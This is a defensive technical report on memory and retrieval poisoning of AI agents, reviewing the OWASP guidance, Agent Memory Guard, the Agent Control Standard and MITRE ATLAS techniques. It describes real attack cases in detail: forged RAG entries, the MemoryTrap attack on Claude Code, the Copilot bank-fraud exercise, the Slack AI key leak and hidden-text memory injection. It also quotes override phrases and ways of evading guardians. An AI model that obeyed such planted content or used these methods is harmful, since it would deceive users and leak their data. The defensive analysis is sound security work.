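Content validation has the strictest wording, since "all" and "before commit" rule out sampling and overnight scans. An assessor could test whether any write bypasses the scanner, but OWASP doesn't specify how good the scanner must be, only that it should combine rules and AI.

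Velida's suggested rules match phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", the word "system" followed by a colon, and mentions of credit cards or social security numbers. They would pass the line about the approved scanner, which contains none of these, but would flag an ordinary ticket with the line "Operating system: Windows 11".

Least privilege doesn't separate reading from writing. Biotrackr's agent has a role that lets it read, change and delete conversations in one database account. Velida counts this as least privilege because the agent can't reach other resources, which is a reasonable reading of the guideline. But an attacker who controls the agent's use of that role could alter any conversation in the account.

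Encryption is also a weak integrity control. It stops someone who steals a disk from reading the memories, but anyone with a valid account can still write to memory. None of the Top 10 entry's nine guidelines recommends hashes or signatures on stored entries, so the threat guide, which includes cryptographic validation, covers tamper protection more fully.

Segmentation fails if it misses a store. Biotrackr keeps each conversation in its own database partition, but all sessions share its cache of tool results. The cache labels entries by date but not by session, so one session could receive a result stored by another. Velida accepts this risk in a single-user project and recommends adding the session to the label. For a product with many users, he also recommends separating users, since one user can have many sessions.

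### What ASI06 adds to the LLM list

Unlike LLM08:2025, ASI06 covers expiry, versioning, rollback and keeping the agent's own output separate. It also recommends detecting suspicious updates, which requires some record of each change to an entry. OWASP doesn't say whether that record must include the entry's previous text.

The guidance emphasizes time because poisoned entries can persist. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* describes entries that take effect days or weeks after they are written. Velida makes the same point about saved conversations, where a poisoned message can lie dormant in the database until the user reopens the chat. Expiry shortens the period in which this can happen, but a limit of several weeks doesn't stop an attack that works the next morning.

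OWASP's guideline on self-reinforcing memory addresses "bootstrap poisoning", in which an agent saves its own output, later reads it as established fact and builds on it. Biotrackr saves the assistant's answers but not the raw tool results behind them, and fetches fresh data when a conversation resumes. Velida thinks this design meets the guideline, but he concedes that the assistant's earlier answers return to its context when a user continues an old chat, so a false answer from the previous week can still affect the next one.

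ASI06 also covers contaminated memory that passes between cooperating agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists this among the entry's examples and describes it as compounding the harm. The guidelines for shared stores call for a separate namespace per tenant, which keeps customers apart but does not stop contamination from spreading between agents working for the same customer.

An unofficial guide titled *ASI06* gives an invented example of this gap. A customer tells a support agent that a certain account is a test account, exempt from transaction limits and audit logging, and the agent saves this to a store it shares with two other agents. The agent that processes transactions then skips the limit, and the one that checks compliance skips the audit. All three agents belong to one company, so per-tenant namespaces would not prevent this. The guide recommends giving each agent its own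 namespace and keeping customer-facing agents from writing to the shared one.

OWASP's threat guide is more useful here than ASI06. Playbook 6, on systems with several agents, calls for authenticating messages between agents and for isolating a rogue agent along with its memory.

### Where ASI06 meets prompt injection and supply-chain risk

Vectorize distinguishes ASI06 from prompt injection by duration, because an injection resets when the session ends, while a poisoned memory persists. The distinction is useful, but it describes the effect more than the method. An attacker who wants an agent to save a false note may use the same hidden instruction as one who wants a single bad answer. Respan reports that the 2026 LLM list includes persistent memory among the routes for injection.

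Velida points to an overlap within the agentic list too. Malicious content in a tool result falls under ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) when it redirects the agent immediately, and under ASI06 when the system caches or stores it.

OWASP's T17, on supply-chain risk, covers components that go into the agent before or while it is built and updated, such as a library or a prompt template from a remote source. Memory poisoning instead changes what the agent has learned in use. The unofficial guide also contrasts memory poisoning with training-data poisoning, which it classes as a supply-chain attack. Training data shapes the model for every user, and repairing the model requires retraining. A poisoned memory affects whoever shares the store, and deleting the entry can fix it. This distinction holds for training data, but the 2026 LLM entry on poisoning now also covers retrieved and reused data, so a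 poisoned RAG document can fall under both lists.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (May 2026) describes how one attack can cross all of these borders. The co-lead of ASI06 wrote the post and was on the Cisco team that found the weakness, which is in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The team named it MemoryTrap. A developer copies a code repository and asks the agent for help. The agent notices missing npm packages and suggests installing them, and the developer approves. The malicious payload then reaches the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks, which are scripts the tool runs automatically at set points. It also influences the system prompt. That one approval affects later sessions in other projects, even after a restart.

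The attack arrived through a software package, used a prompt injection as its payload, and did its lasting damage in memory. The co-lead classifies it under ASI06 because of that persistence. For a defender, how the write happened matters more than the category. An npm package can run a script during installation with the permissions of the person who approved it. If the payload used such a script, it changed the memory files directly, without the agent deciding to save anything. A scanner on the agent's save function would then have had nothing to check, but a hash comparison on the files could have exposed the change.

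After Cisco reported the problem, Claude Code version 2.1.50 removed user memories from the system prompt. The co-lead calls this the right fix for that path. The change gives a poisoned memory less authority but doesn't restrict who can write one, so the agent could still read a false note as ordinary context.

The co-lead's broader advice is to give memory the same scrutiny as credentials and execution paths. The post has no new list of controls, and its evidence is one vulnerability that the co-lead's own team found. It mainly adds to the guidance by counting hooks and local configuration files as memory, since they also steer later sessions. A team that protects only the memory database would miss them. OWASP has since backed a software project for ASI06, Agent Memory Guard, which Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes as the reference implementation.

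### Choices left to the defender

Two developers can follow ASI06 and build very different systems. The table compares Velida's choices, some of which are only suggestions for later versions, with those in the unofficial guide.

| Choice | Velida | Unofficial guide |
|---|---|---|
| What is a trusted source? | Biotrackr's own database and its authenticated interfaces | Administrators, through a secure channel; tool results also count as high confidence |
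| Who approves a memory? | A "human verified" mark, with no reviewer named | A human reviewer, such as the security engineer, for anything touching authorisation, access control or compliance |
| When does a memory expire? | After 90 days, or about 30 for sensitive conversations | After a set period, for example 30 days |
| What do the filters look for? | Known injection phrases and personal data | Claims about policy, redirected addresses, changed data classes and imitation system messages |

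Velida treats the conversation database as an authenticated source because the agent has to prove its identity to read from it. This authenticates the database but not the people whose messages it stores. Biotrackr stores user messages without scanning them, so an attacker's message would also count as coming from an authenticated source. OWASP's wording allows Velida's reading because it doesn't specify whether a source is the system that holds a memory or the person who first supplied it.

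The unofficial guide avoids that mistake by labelling each memory with its origin. Anything a user claims gets the lowest trust level and can never decide policy or security questions, but what the agent infers from tool outputs gets high confidence. The triage agent reads tickets through a tool, so an intruder's note about the approved scanner could get a better label than the same sentence typed into the chat.

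OWASP also leaves open whether a person must approve a memory write. Its guidelines require human review for high-risk actions, and PointGuard AI's summary mentions human review for high-risk recalls, but neither covers the write itself. OWASP's example of two factors for high-impact memory is a provenance score plus a human-verified tag, which would involve a person before the memory is relied on.

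Velida's sketch of this rule is looser. A message needs a trust score of at least 0.7, and it must be either verified by a person or less than 24 hours old. New messages start with a score of 1.0, so a poisoned message passes both tests for its first day without human review. An attacker who can prompt the agent during that day could exploit the message.

Expiry depends on numbers that OWASP doesn't supply. For ordinary context, Velida suggests multiplying a message's trust score by e^(−0.01 × *t*), where *t* is its age in days, and discarding the message once its score falls below 0.5. A message that starts at 1.0 stays in use for about 69 days. When the alert about the scanner arrives after three weeks, the note's score is still about 0.81, so the agent would read it. The 30-day limit in the unofficial guide wouldn't have removed it by then either. OWASP asks defenders to expire "unverified"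 memory, so a system that marks every entry as verified on arrival would comply with the wording without expiring anything.

The effect of the rule on the agent's own outputs depends on what counts as "trusted" memory. In three of the four write channels that Dash and colleagues describe, the model decides what to save or writes the entry. A strict reading keeps nearly all of those summaries, notes and procedures out of trusted memory until something other than the agent has checked them. But a developer who reads the rule loosely can label the agent's notes as ordinary memory and change nothing, even if the agent relies on them as much as it does on trusted memory.

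## Which OWASP projects turn the advice into tests or software?

Four OWASP projects go beyond its lists of risks. The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) gives assessors requirements to check, and the AI Testing Guide helps testers plan tests of an AI system. Agent Memory Guard is software that can stop an agent from saving a bad memory. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) defines common points where such software can intervene on any agent platform.

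Agent Memory Guard and the ACS do more for agent memory than for retrieval stores because they take effect when an agent acts, and most documents enter a retrieval store through a connector with no agent involved. A team that runs a RAG assistant depends mainly on the AISVS and testing.

| Project | Version | Maturity | Use on the write path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS | 1.0, with 1.01 in development | Stable release | Requirements for an audit |
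| AI Testing Guide | 1.0 | OWASP incubator project | Planning tests |
| Agent Memory Guard | Below 0.3 in June 2026 | Early software, reference implementation for ASI06 | Screens an agent's memory reads and writes |
| ACS | 0.1.0 | First version of a specification | Lets a policy block a memory write |

### Requirements in the AISVS

The AISVS had no official release in March 2026, but OWASP had published version 1.0 by August. OWASP locks each release in its own folder, so the text of 1.0 will not change, but the next minor version can add, remove or substantially edit requirements.

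The AISVS numbering changed between OWASP's March draft, which had 14 chapters, and version 1.0, which has 12. The draft's inventory of controls, Appendix D (*付録 D* in a Japanese translation), lists cryptographic signatures for write-only or append-only logs under requirement 13.1.6. Such a log would help a team prove who wrote to a store. Version 1.0 covers monitoring and logging in chapter 12 and has no chapter 13, so a contract that cites "AISVS 13.1.6" uses a number that doesn't exist in the current standard. OWASP advises putting the version before the identifier, as in v1.0-C9.4.3.

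Chapter 8, on memory, embeddings and vector databases, kept its number. It is the natural place to look for rules about a store, but a write passes through systems that belong to other chapters:

- Chapter 2, on input validation, bears on text before anyone stores it.
- Chapter 5, on access control and identity, bears on the accounts that connectors and agents use.
- Chapter 9, on orchestration and agents, includes a section on agents' identities.
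- Chapter 12, on monitoring and logging, bears on the record of each write.

Some chapter titles also changed between the draft and the release. "User Input Validation" became "Input Validation", and the access-control chapter's title now names AI components as well as users. Both changes suit a write path where much of the text comes from connectors rather than people typing. The supply-chain chapter's title narrowed from "Models, Frameworks & Data" to "Models". Titles are weak evidence of what the requirements cover, but a team that indexes outside threat feeds should check which chapter now deals with third-party data.

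The standard reads differently from the risk lists because of OWASP's drafting principles. According to the draft's *Preface*, an assessor must be able to confirm each requirement objectively through testing, inspection or audit, and OWASP leaves out aspirational advice. Each control must also address a risk specific to AI systems. General safeguards, such as making people log in to the wiki, belong in the ASVS, OWASP's older standard for web applications. Since the stolen-password runbook starts out in the wiki, an audit of its write path needs both standards.

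An organisation picks one of three levels. Level 1 is the baseline for every AI application, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a consultant's guide for heads of security, suggests Level 1 for internal or lower-risk systems. That could mislead the security team in the running example. Level 2 fits its triage agent better because, although the agent is an internal tool, it closes alerts, and a wrong decision can leave an intruder in the network.

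Beard also describes a requirement that affects memory indirectly. The chapter on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, requires screening tool responses for indirect prompt injection before they reach the model. This prevents some bad writes to memory, because an agent can't summarise text it never receives. The ticket about the approved scanner would probably pass the screening, because it makes a claim and doesn't instruct the model to do anything.

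### What a tester does with a requirement

OWASP's example of a requirement is v1.0-C9.4.3, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." If the triage agent's credential allows it to write to memory, rotating the credential (replacing it with a new one) limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy.

A tester would compare the rotation schedule with the log of recent credential replacements. The tester could then try to save a harmless memory with the previous credential, which the store should reject with an authentication error. The schedule, the log and the rejected request would be kept as evidence. The attempted write goes beyond the requirement's wording, which calls for rotation but doesn't mention retiring the old credential. The wording also sets no interval, so a team that replaces credentials on a five-year schedule would pass.

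The LLM Security Verification Standard, an older draft separate from the AISVS, has a requirement that deals more directly with writing. The draft is at version 0.0.1 and isn't current guidance. Requirement 4.2, in the chapter *V4. Model Memory and Storage*, says long-term storage must keep users' data apart, so that one user can't read another's data or "inject false records for other users". It applies at all three levels.

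A tester needs more than a login to test a rule like this. AppSec Labs, a security-testing firm, asks its clients for two accounts with different data, write access to at least one indexed source, access to what the system retrieved for a given answer, and a test index that the client can rebuild after the tester poisons it. Suppose the two accounts belong to Anna and Ben, and Ben's agent handles alerts. The test could run as follows.

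| Step | Request | Expected result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Anna saves a note about a scanner in her own memory | The store accepts it | The response and the new record's identifier |
| 2. Insert | Anna's session sends the same note with Ben's user ID as the owner | Refusal, such as HTTP status 403, and no new record for Ben | The request, the response and a list of Ben's records before and after |
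| 3. Update | Anna's session tries to overwrite one of Ben's notes | Refusal, and Ben's note stays the same | Fingerprints of the note before and after |
| 4. Conversation | Anna asks the agent, in ordinary words, to remember the note for Ben | No new record for Ben | The agent's tool calls and the list of Ben's records |
| 5. Recall | Ben asks his agent about the scanner | Nothing from Anna's note appears | The list of memories the agent retrieved |

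Without the baseline, a store that was offline or rejected every write would appear to pass. In step 2, some systems will ignore the false owner and save the note under Anna's name. This doesn't affect Ben, so the system meets the requirement, but the tester should record that it accepted a malformed request without returning an error.

A refusal from the model in step 4 can be falsely reassuring, because it shows only that the model declined that wording on that attempt. The tester has to establish that the store itself would have rejected the request, which is why steps 2 and 3 bypass the model.

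The draft leaves gaps that a tester has to settle with the client beforehand. It covers false records but doesn't mention deletion, so Anna could erase Ben's note about a real intrusion without clearly breaking the rule. The rule is harder to apply to shared memory because, read literally, it would count any false entry there as a failure, since other users will read it. A practical version would name who may write to shared memory and have the tester check whether anyone else can.

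The draft also requires, in 4.4, that vector databases and caches authenticate their "consumers". This would block unauthenticated access, but it doesn't specify what a program may write once it has logged in.

### The AI Testing Guide and ingestion

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* divides its tests into four groups, for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. OWASP has published version 1.0 and classes the guide as an incubator project, the entry stage for its projects. Cyber Compliance Watch, which catalogues security guidance, describes it as a practical guide for developers, security testers and auditors.

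A poisoned runbook spans three of those groups. The false text is a data problem, the connector that imported it is infrastructure, and the harmful answer appears in the application. A poisoned entry affects only the questions that retrieve it, so a tester who looks only at the application may ask a few questions, get good answers and conclude that the store is clean. The tester needs to check the ingestion route separately.

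One easy way to find out who can add text to the index is to plant a different harmless, made-up word in each source. The tester emails one word to the helpdesk, puts another in a wiki comment and hides a third in white text in a document. The operator then searches the index for all of them. Each hit shows that people who can write to that source can get text into the index. The tester can also delete the originals and time how long the stored copies remain.

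Testers usually classify a flaw with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity, fits a pipeline that accepts a forged runbook as the company's own. It fits a helpdesk inbox less well, because the inbox is meant to take messages from strangers, and a pipeline that labels a ticket as coming from a stranger has made no mistake. The flaw arises if that ticket later turns up among approved procedures.

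AppSec Labs has a test for ingestion that uses other weakness classes, CWE-918 and CWE-400. CWE-918, server-side request forgery, means that an attacker can make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. CWE-400 means that an input can use up a system's resources. The tester submits a crafted document and looks for signs such as the following:

- The ingestion program contacts a server that the tester controls.
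- The program follows a link to remote content while it reads the document.
- Its use of computing resources grows without limit.
- It accepts file types that the documentation doesn't mention.

Remote content can also undermine a document review. If the program fetches text from a link during ingestion, an attacker can show the reviewer harmless text and replace it before the program reads it. The approved document itself would not change, but the stored chunks would contain text that nobody approved. AppSec Labs says a tester can automate the check for outside connections but must work out manually what the pipeline will accept.

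### What Agent Memory Guard checks

Agent Memory Guard sits between an agent and its memory store and screens everything the agent writes or reads back. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory* dates the software's release to 1 June 2026, but vgudur297 (2026), in *Agent Memory Guard*, had already posted it to a project-sharing site on 29 May. The listing shows more than 3,800 downloads, a figure that can include automated installations and so overstate the number of users.

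The checks run in a sequence of detectors, which look for signs of prompt injection, secrets and personal data, among other things, according to the project's page on the Python Package Index. A separate policy file determines what happens next. According to Kiteworks, the guard can let the write through, remove the sensitive part, quarantine the entry or block it. Because the policy is separate, a team can make it stricter without rewriting the detectors.

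The guard also checks for tampering by keeping a SHA-256 fingerprint of each entry the team has marked as permanent, such as a user's identity number. This exposes edits made directly in the database and fills a gap in ASI06, but a fingerprint can only protect an entry that should never change. The note about the approved scanner is new when the agent saves it, so the guard has no earlier version to compare it with.

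The detectors may not help with the scanner note either. The developer, Gudur, told Help Net Security that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, drafted some of the search patterns, and that the project then validated them against providers' documentation. This method works for passwords and access keys because many of them follow a published format, but a false statement about a scanner has no format to match.

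The guard's provenance system is more promising here because it classifies entries by their source. A team could write a policy that quarantines any entry from a ticket if it concerns which alerts to ignore. That works only if the source is labeled correctly. When an agent reads a ticket and writes its own summary, a careless integration could record the agent as the source, making the summary look more trustworthy than the ticket.

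The guard can also take snapshots of memory and restore them, but like the snapshots in OWASP's playbook, they may include bad entries that nobody has noticed.

### How far to trust the detection rates

Kiteworks reports that the guard has a recall of 92.5% (the share of attacks it catches) and a precision of 100% (the share of its alarms that are real attacks). Gudur tested the design on 40 malicious entries that the project selected by hand. If the recall comes from that set, the guard caught 37 of the 40.

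The 40 entries are a small sample, and they were not randomly selected from real attacks. Even if they had been, 37 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 97%, on a 95% confidence interval. The same project chose the attacks and designed the defence, so the result shows that the software catches the kinds of attack its makers had in mind.

The perfect precision could be more misleading, because precision depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 memory writes in a month, 10 of them malicious, and the guard wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch about 9 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms:

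precision = 9.25 / (9.25 + 99.9) ≈ 8.5%

Someone would have to review nearly 110 entries to find those 9 attacks. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%, the project would need to test about 300 harmless entries with no false alarms. A security team can start by running the guard on its own old tickets before letting it block anything.

Speed is less of a concern, since Kiteworks reports a median of 59 microseconds per check, far less time than a language model needs to write a sentence. This suggests that the guard relies mostly on fixed rules, which take little compute and are predictable but are easy to evade by rephrasing.

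The roadmap described in *Stop AI agents from being weaponized through their own memory* addresses part of this problem. Version 0.3.0 lets teams plug in private detectors, which would be harder for attackers to test attacks against than the public standard rules. Version 0.4.0 adds machine-learning detection of entries with unusual meaning. The scanner note might still look normal to such a detector, since security teams often save notes about approved scanners.

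### Can a policy block a memory write under the ACS?

Under the ACS, a policy can block a memory write if the agent's platform supports it. OWASP presented the standard as a new resource alongside the 2026 LLM list in September 2026, although Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* had described version 0.1.0 by June. Pillar Security sells AI security products and helped develop the standard, so it has an interest in the standard's success.

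The ACS relies on hooks, which are pieces of code that the agent's platform runs just before an action so that another program can intervene. That program, which Pillar calls a Guardian Agent, can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action. The hooks in version 0.1.0 cover tool calls, memory reads and writes, and knowledge retrieval, among other events.

For the triage agent, the sequence would be as follows:

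1. The agent reads the ticket and decides to save the line about the scanner.
2. The platform pauses the save and sends the details to the guardian.
3. The guardian applies the team's policy and, in this case, denies the write.
4. The platform discards the note, and later sessions never see it.

The guardian receives the action's context, including the agent's identity and earlier turns in the session. It could therefore detect that the agent had just read a ticket from outside the company, which the note's text alone might not reveal. If the guardian refers the decision to a person, the memory write also gets human approval, which ASI06 doesn't explicitly require.

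OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes an open foundation for policies that work across different agent frameworks. Pillar says that all security vendors share the same interface, but each decides on its own implementation. The standard therefore gives a team a place to enforce a rule about which memories are acceptable, but the team or its vendor still has to write that rule. By convention, a version number that starts with zero also means that the interface may change.

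A buyer should ask whether the platform calls the memory hook for every write, including the summaries it makes when a session grows too long. The buyer should also ask what happens if the guardian crashes or takes too long to respond, because a platform that then lets the write through gives an attacker a reason to overload the guardian first.

A guardian that can change a memory before the agent saves it effectively has write access, so anyone who controls its policy can alter what the agent remembers. The team should restrict and log changes to that policy as strictly as changes to the memory.

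Hooks also miss writes that don't go through the agent. Pillar's list of hooks includes one for retrieving knowledge but none for adding documents to a retrieval store. If an intruder edits the runbook wiki and the connector copies the page overnight, the first hook that could fire is the one for retrieval, when an analyst asks a question. In the MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code, a hook on tool calls could have stopped the agent from installing the malicious package, but a memory hook, like a scanner on the save function, would have missed any direct change to the memory files.

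## What does MITRE ATLAS record, and which defences does it link to?

MITRE ATLAS breaks an attack on a retrieval store into finer steps than the OWASP lists do, but links few defences to those steps. Release 2026.07 of the MITRE ATLAS (2026) data file has separate techniques for finding out what a store indexes, writing content for it, getting that content in and disguising it. The defences linked to these techniques mostly filter retrieved text or test the system. ATLAS covers defences for agent memory better, with one mitigation that addresses who may write, where an entry came from and how to undo a bad write.

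MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Each technique in ATLAS belongs to at least one tactic, which is the attacker's goal at that stage, such as reconnaissance or persistence (keeping a foothold). ATLAS also links techniques to mitigations, usually with a sentence on how the mitigation helps. A security team that starts from an attack will use these links to look for defences, so it may overlook a useful control if a link is missing.

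The header of the 2026.07 file still gives 27 May as its last modification date, although MITRE changed many entries on 31 July, so the dates on the entries are a more reliable way to check a copy. A newer release probably exists, because *SoK* (2026), an October paper on prompt injection, lists ATLAS techniques that are not in 2026.07, including one on reconstructing an AI agent's environment.

### From finding the store to filling it

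An intruder who wants the security team's assistant to give bad advice about stolen passwords first has to learn which sources the assistant indexes. MITRE calls this technique Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (T0064). Public documentation or the assistant itself may reveal the sources. If the assistant cites a wiki page under every answer, anyone who can ask it a question learns that the wiki is indexed.

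The intruder then writes a page that will be retrieved when someone asks about stolen passwords. MITRE ATLAS lists this technique as Retrieval Content Crafting (T0066). According to ATLAS, the page can include a prompt injection but doesn't have to, so a false procedure with no hidden instruction also counts. These two kinds of page would most naturally fall under different risks in OWASP's 2026 LLM list.

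An intruder can get the page into the store by breaking in and writing to the database, or by putting the page where the connector will collect it during normal ingestion. RAG Poisoning (T0070) covers the result, which is malicious content in indexed data that contaminates later answers. A related technique, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093), describes how outsiders get content in through email, shared documents, service desks and text in images that the system converts during ingestion. Defenders find these same effective writers when they list the store's sources.

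An intruder might also point the agent at a different index without changing the documents. MITRE covers this under Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081), which includes tampering with or replacing an agent's knowledge sources.

| Technique | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| T0064 Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated |
| T0066 Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource development | Demonstrated |
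| T0070 RAG Poisoning | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| T0071 False RAG Entry Injection | Defence evasion | Demonstrated |
| T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| T0080.000 Memory | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| T0080.001 Thread | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| T0099 AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Persistence | Feasible |

MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced the maturity labels in September 2025 to show how much evidence there is that a technique has been used. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" ranks higher and is typically based on an exercise against a realistic system. "Realized" is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, and none of the eight has that label.

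ATLAS's "Demonstrated" label for memory poisoning may be out of date. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), a paper on memory poisoning in systems with several agents, concludes that the threat is operational. It cites a February 2026 report in which Microsoft's Defender team found 31 companies in 14 industries actively using the technique within a 60-day period. MITRE last changed its memory entry in May 2026 and left the label as it was. It may have missed the report, or it may not count companies' use of the technique as an attack. Either way, a team that ranks risks by maturity shouldn't treat the label as proof that nobody uses the technique outside a laboratory.

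### A false document inside a genuine entry

False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) exploits the way a RAG system presents search results to the model. Markers or headings in the prompt usually show where each retrieved document begins and who wrote it. If an intruder's text imitates those markers, the model can treat one passage as two documents.

Suppose an outsider opens a ticket about a broken printer. Halfway down, the ticket's text imitates the end of one search result and the start of another, with a title, an author and a date. The rest reads like an official runbook.

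| | In the store | As the model may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | One ticket | A ticket and a runbook |
| Title | Printer on floor 3 | Printer on floor 3; Approved scanners |
| Author | An outside sender | An outside sender; the head of security operations |
| Identifier | One, for the ticket | None for the runbook |

An analyst notices a strange answer that cites a runbook called "Approved scanners" and asks the administrator to delete the runbook. The administrator searches the index for that title and finds no such record. The only thing to delete is the ticket, and nothing in its title, author or label suggests a connection to the runbook. According to MITRE ATLAS, the false document also bypasses data monitoring tools because it has no record of its own, and a defender cannot delete it directly.

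Deleting the host entry removes the false document, but it also removes the genuine content around it. That hardly matters for a printer ticket, but if the intruder had planted the text in a comment on the real runbook for stolen passwords, the team would have to remove it from the source page and index the page again. Deleting only the stored copy might not last, because the connector could import the same page on its next run.

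This technique also weakens provenance labels. The store may correctly record that the ticket came from outside, while the ticket's text names the head of security operations as its author. If the software gives the model both, the prompt contains a true label and a forged one, and the model could rely on either. A team can reduce the problem by stripping or escaping, during ingestion, anything that looks like a document marker, and by tracing a suspicious answer through the identifiers of the retrieved chunks instead of the titles the model reports.

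The intruder needs to know what the markers look like, and ATLAS also lists a technique for discovering them (T0069.000, Special Character Sets). Keeping prompt templates out of public documentation makes the markers harder to discover, though many applications use common frameworks whose formats are public.

### Poisoned memories, threads and tool data

MITRE added AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) in September 2025 as part of a set of agent techniques it developed with Zenity, an AI security company. The technique covers any lasting change to the context an agent's model works from and has two sub-techniques.

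In the first, Memory (T0080.000), MITRE ATLAS describes memory as a user-specific database that ordinary conversation controls, so an attacker can write to it through a prompt injection. This description fits a chatbot that remembers its user's preferences better than it fits the triage agent, because the ticket about the approved scanner contains no instruction to the model, only a false claim that the agent saves on its own. A tester would probably still use T0080.000, since no other technique is closer.

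Thread (T0080.001) covers malicious instructions in a conversation that affect the rest of it. A thread can run over several sessions, and people can share one. In MITRE's example, one malicious message in a Slack channel influences how an agent there treats the other participants. The attack doesn't require a memory write, so a team that screens only memory writes would miss it.

Poisoned context also gets around a common safeguard, used by some agents, of refusing to call tools while untrusted text is in view. Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (M0030) recommends a similar restriction. MITRE describes instructions that wait for a later interaction as one way to bypass the safeguard (T0094, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions). A saved memory has the same effect, because three weeks after the agent read the ticket, the untrusted text is no longer in view and only the agent's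 own note remains.

AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) covers the poisoning of data that an agent fetches through a tool, for instance by querying a ticket system, code repository or search index. MITRE rewrote the entry on 31 July to clarify its boundaries. T0099 applies when the attacker changes data that a legitimate tool then returns. A malicious tool that alters its own responses falls under Runtime Response (T0110.002), and a page on the attacker's own website may count as Drive-by Compromise (T0078).

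The scanner ticket could therefore get three labels: T0093 when the intruder submits it, T0099 when the agent reads it through the ticket tool, and T0080.000 when the agent saves the claim. The labels depend more on the text's route than on its wording. Similarly, *SoK* leaves context poisoning out of its catalogue of prompt injections because the technique concerns the delivery channel and the attack's lifecycle.

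*Oracle Poisoning* (2026), which studies attacks on knowledge graphs that agents consult, argues that ATLAS does not distinguish corruption during training from corruption while a system is running, and asks MITRE for a dedicated technique. The paper maps its own attack to training-data poisoning (T0020) "by analogy". But ATLAS already had two techniques for data that a running system reads, RAG Poisoning (March 2025) and T0099 (November 2025). T0099 names databases and knowledge bases, so it would seem to cover a knowledge graph that an agent queries through a tool. ATLAS does lack a single technique for all such stores, whether a RAG pipeline or a tool reads them.

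The label a team gives an attack affects which defences it finds. ATLAS links seven mitigations to training-data poisoning. One of them is testing the model for backdoors, which can't detect a poisoned runbook or graph because the model hasn't changed. Two others, dataset provenance and access control, would help a great deal, but a team that correctly labels the attack as RAG Poisoning won't find either through ATLAS's links.

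### Who wrote to Copilot and Slack AI?

In both of the best-known retrieval cases, the attacker needed only an ordinary way to send or post a message. PromptRiskDB's *RAG Poisoning*, a page on a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, includes MITRE's accounts of both. Security researchers carried out both attacks as exercises in August 2024, so they show what was possible at the time rather than what criminals did.

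In the Microsoft 365 Copilot case (CS0026), anyone sending a user an email could effectively write to Copilot's retrieval database, because Copilot added received emails to it. Researchers from Zenity sent an email that was likely to match a search for a supplier's bank details before a transfer, and it gave the attacker's account instead of the real one. The rest of the email made Copilot treat this text as a retrieved document, ignore other sources and cite the email as its reference.

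The exercise used Retrieval Content Crafting for the bank details, False RAG Entry Injection for the imitation search result, and a citation manipulation technique (T0067.000) for the arranged reference. The citation probably did the most to make the fraud convincing, because a careful user who checked for a source would find one. Microsoft responded that it was investigating and was continuously improving its systems.

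MITRE's title for the case describes an attack carried out "as an Insider", but the account mentions only an email that Copilot ingested, and finance departments routinely receive email from strangers. A defender who reads only the title could wrongly conclude that staff vetting is the main safeguard.

In the Slack AI case (CS0035), anyone who could post in a public channel of the workplace chat service could add text to the assistant's retrieval database. PromptArmor, a security company, posted a malicious prompt in a public channel, and Slack AI ingested it. When another user asked Slack AI about an API key (a secret code that gives software access to a service) stored in a private channel, the search also returned the malicious post. The model followed the post's instructions, which tried to leak the key through what looked like an error message. According to PromptRiskDB, the same method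 could target other private messages or support a wider phishing campaign.

The attacker used permission to write in one place to reach text in a private channel, without needing permission to read that channel. The victim had permission to read both the key and the post, so Slack AI could put both in one prompt without breaking any read rule.

A newer MITRE ATLAS case (CS0066) involves memory. Researchers hid instructions in an email, for example in white text on a white background, and sent it to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. The instructions caused ChatGPT to create or change memories so that it would retain sensitive information from conversations and carry out the attacker's actions in later ones. The victim never knowingly interacted with the email. Again, anyone with the victim's address could effectively write to the memory, although it belonged to the victim's account.

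### Which defences link to which techniques

The 2026.07 file has 37 mitigations, and four of them link to the eight entries in the table of techniques above, with eleven links in total. The last three rows list mitigations that a defender might expect to find but that have no link.

| Mitigation | Linked techniques | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| M0000 Limit Public Release of Information | T0064 | Before the attack |
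| M0020 Generative AI Guardrails | T0066, T0070, T0071, T0099 | Mainly when the system retrieves content |
| M0031 Memory Hardening | T0080, T0080.000 | When the agent writes, and afterwards |
| M0035 AI Red Team | T0070, T0080, T0080.000, T0080.001 | During a test |
| M0005 Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | None | While data is in storage |
| M0014 Verify AI Artifacts | None | When someone checks a file |
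| M0025 Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | None | When data enters or changes |

ATLAS links no mitigation to T0093, the technique for getting text into a system through email or a service desk, even though the attackers in the Copilot and ChatGPT cases used it.

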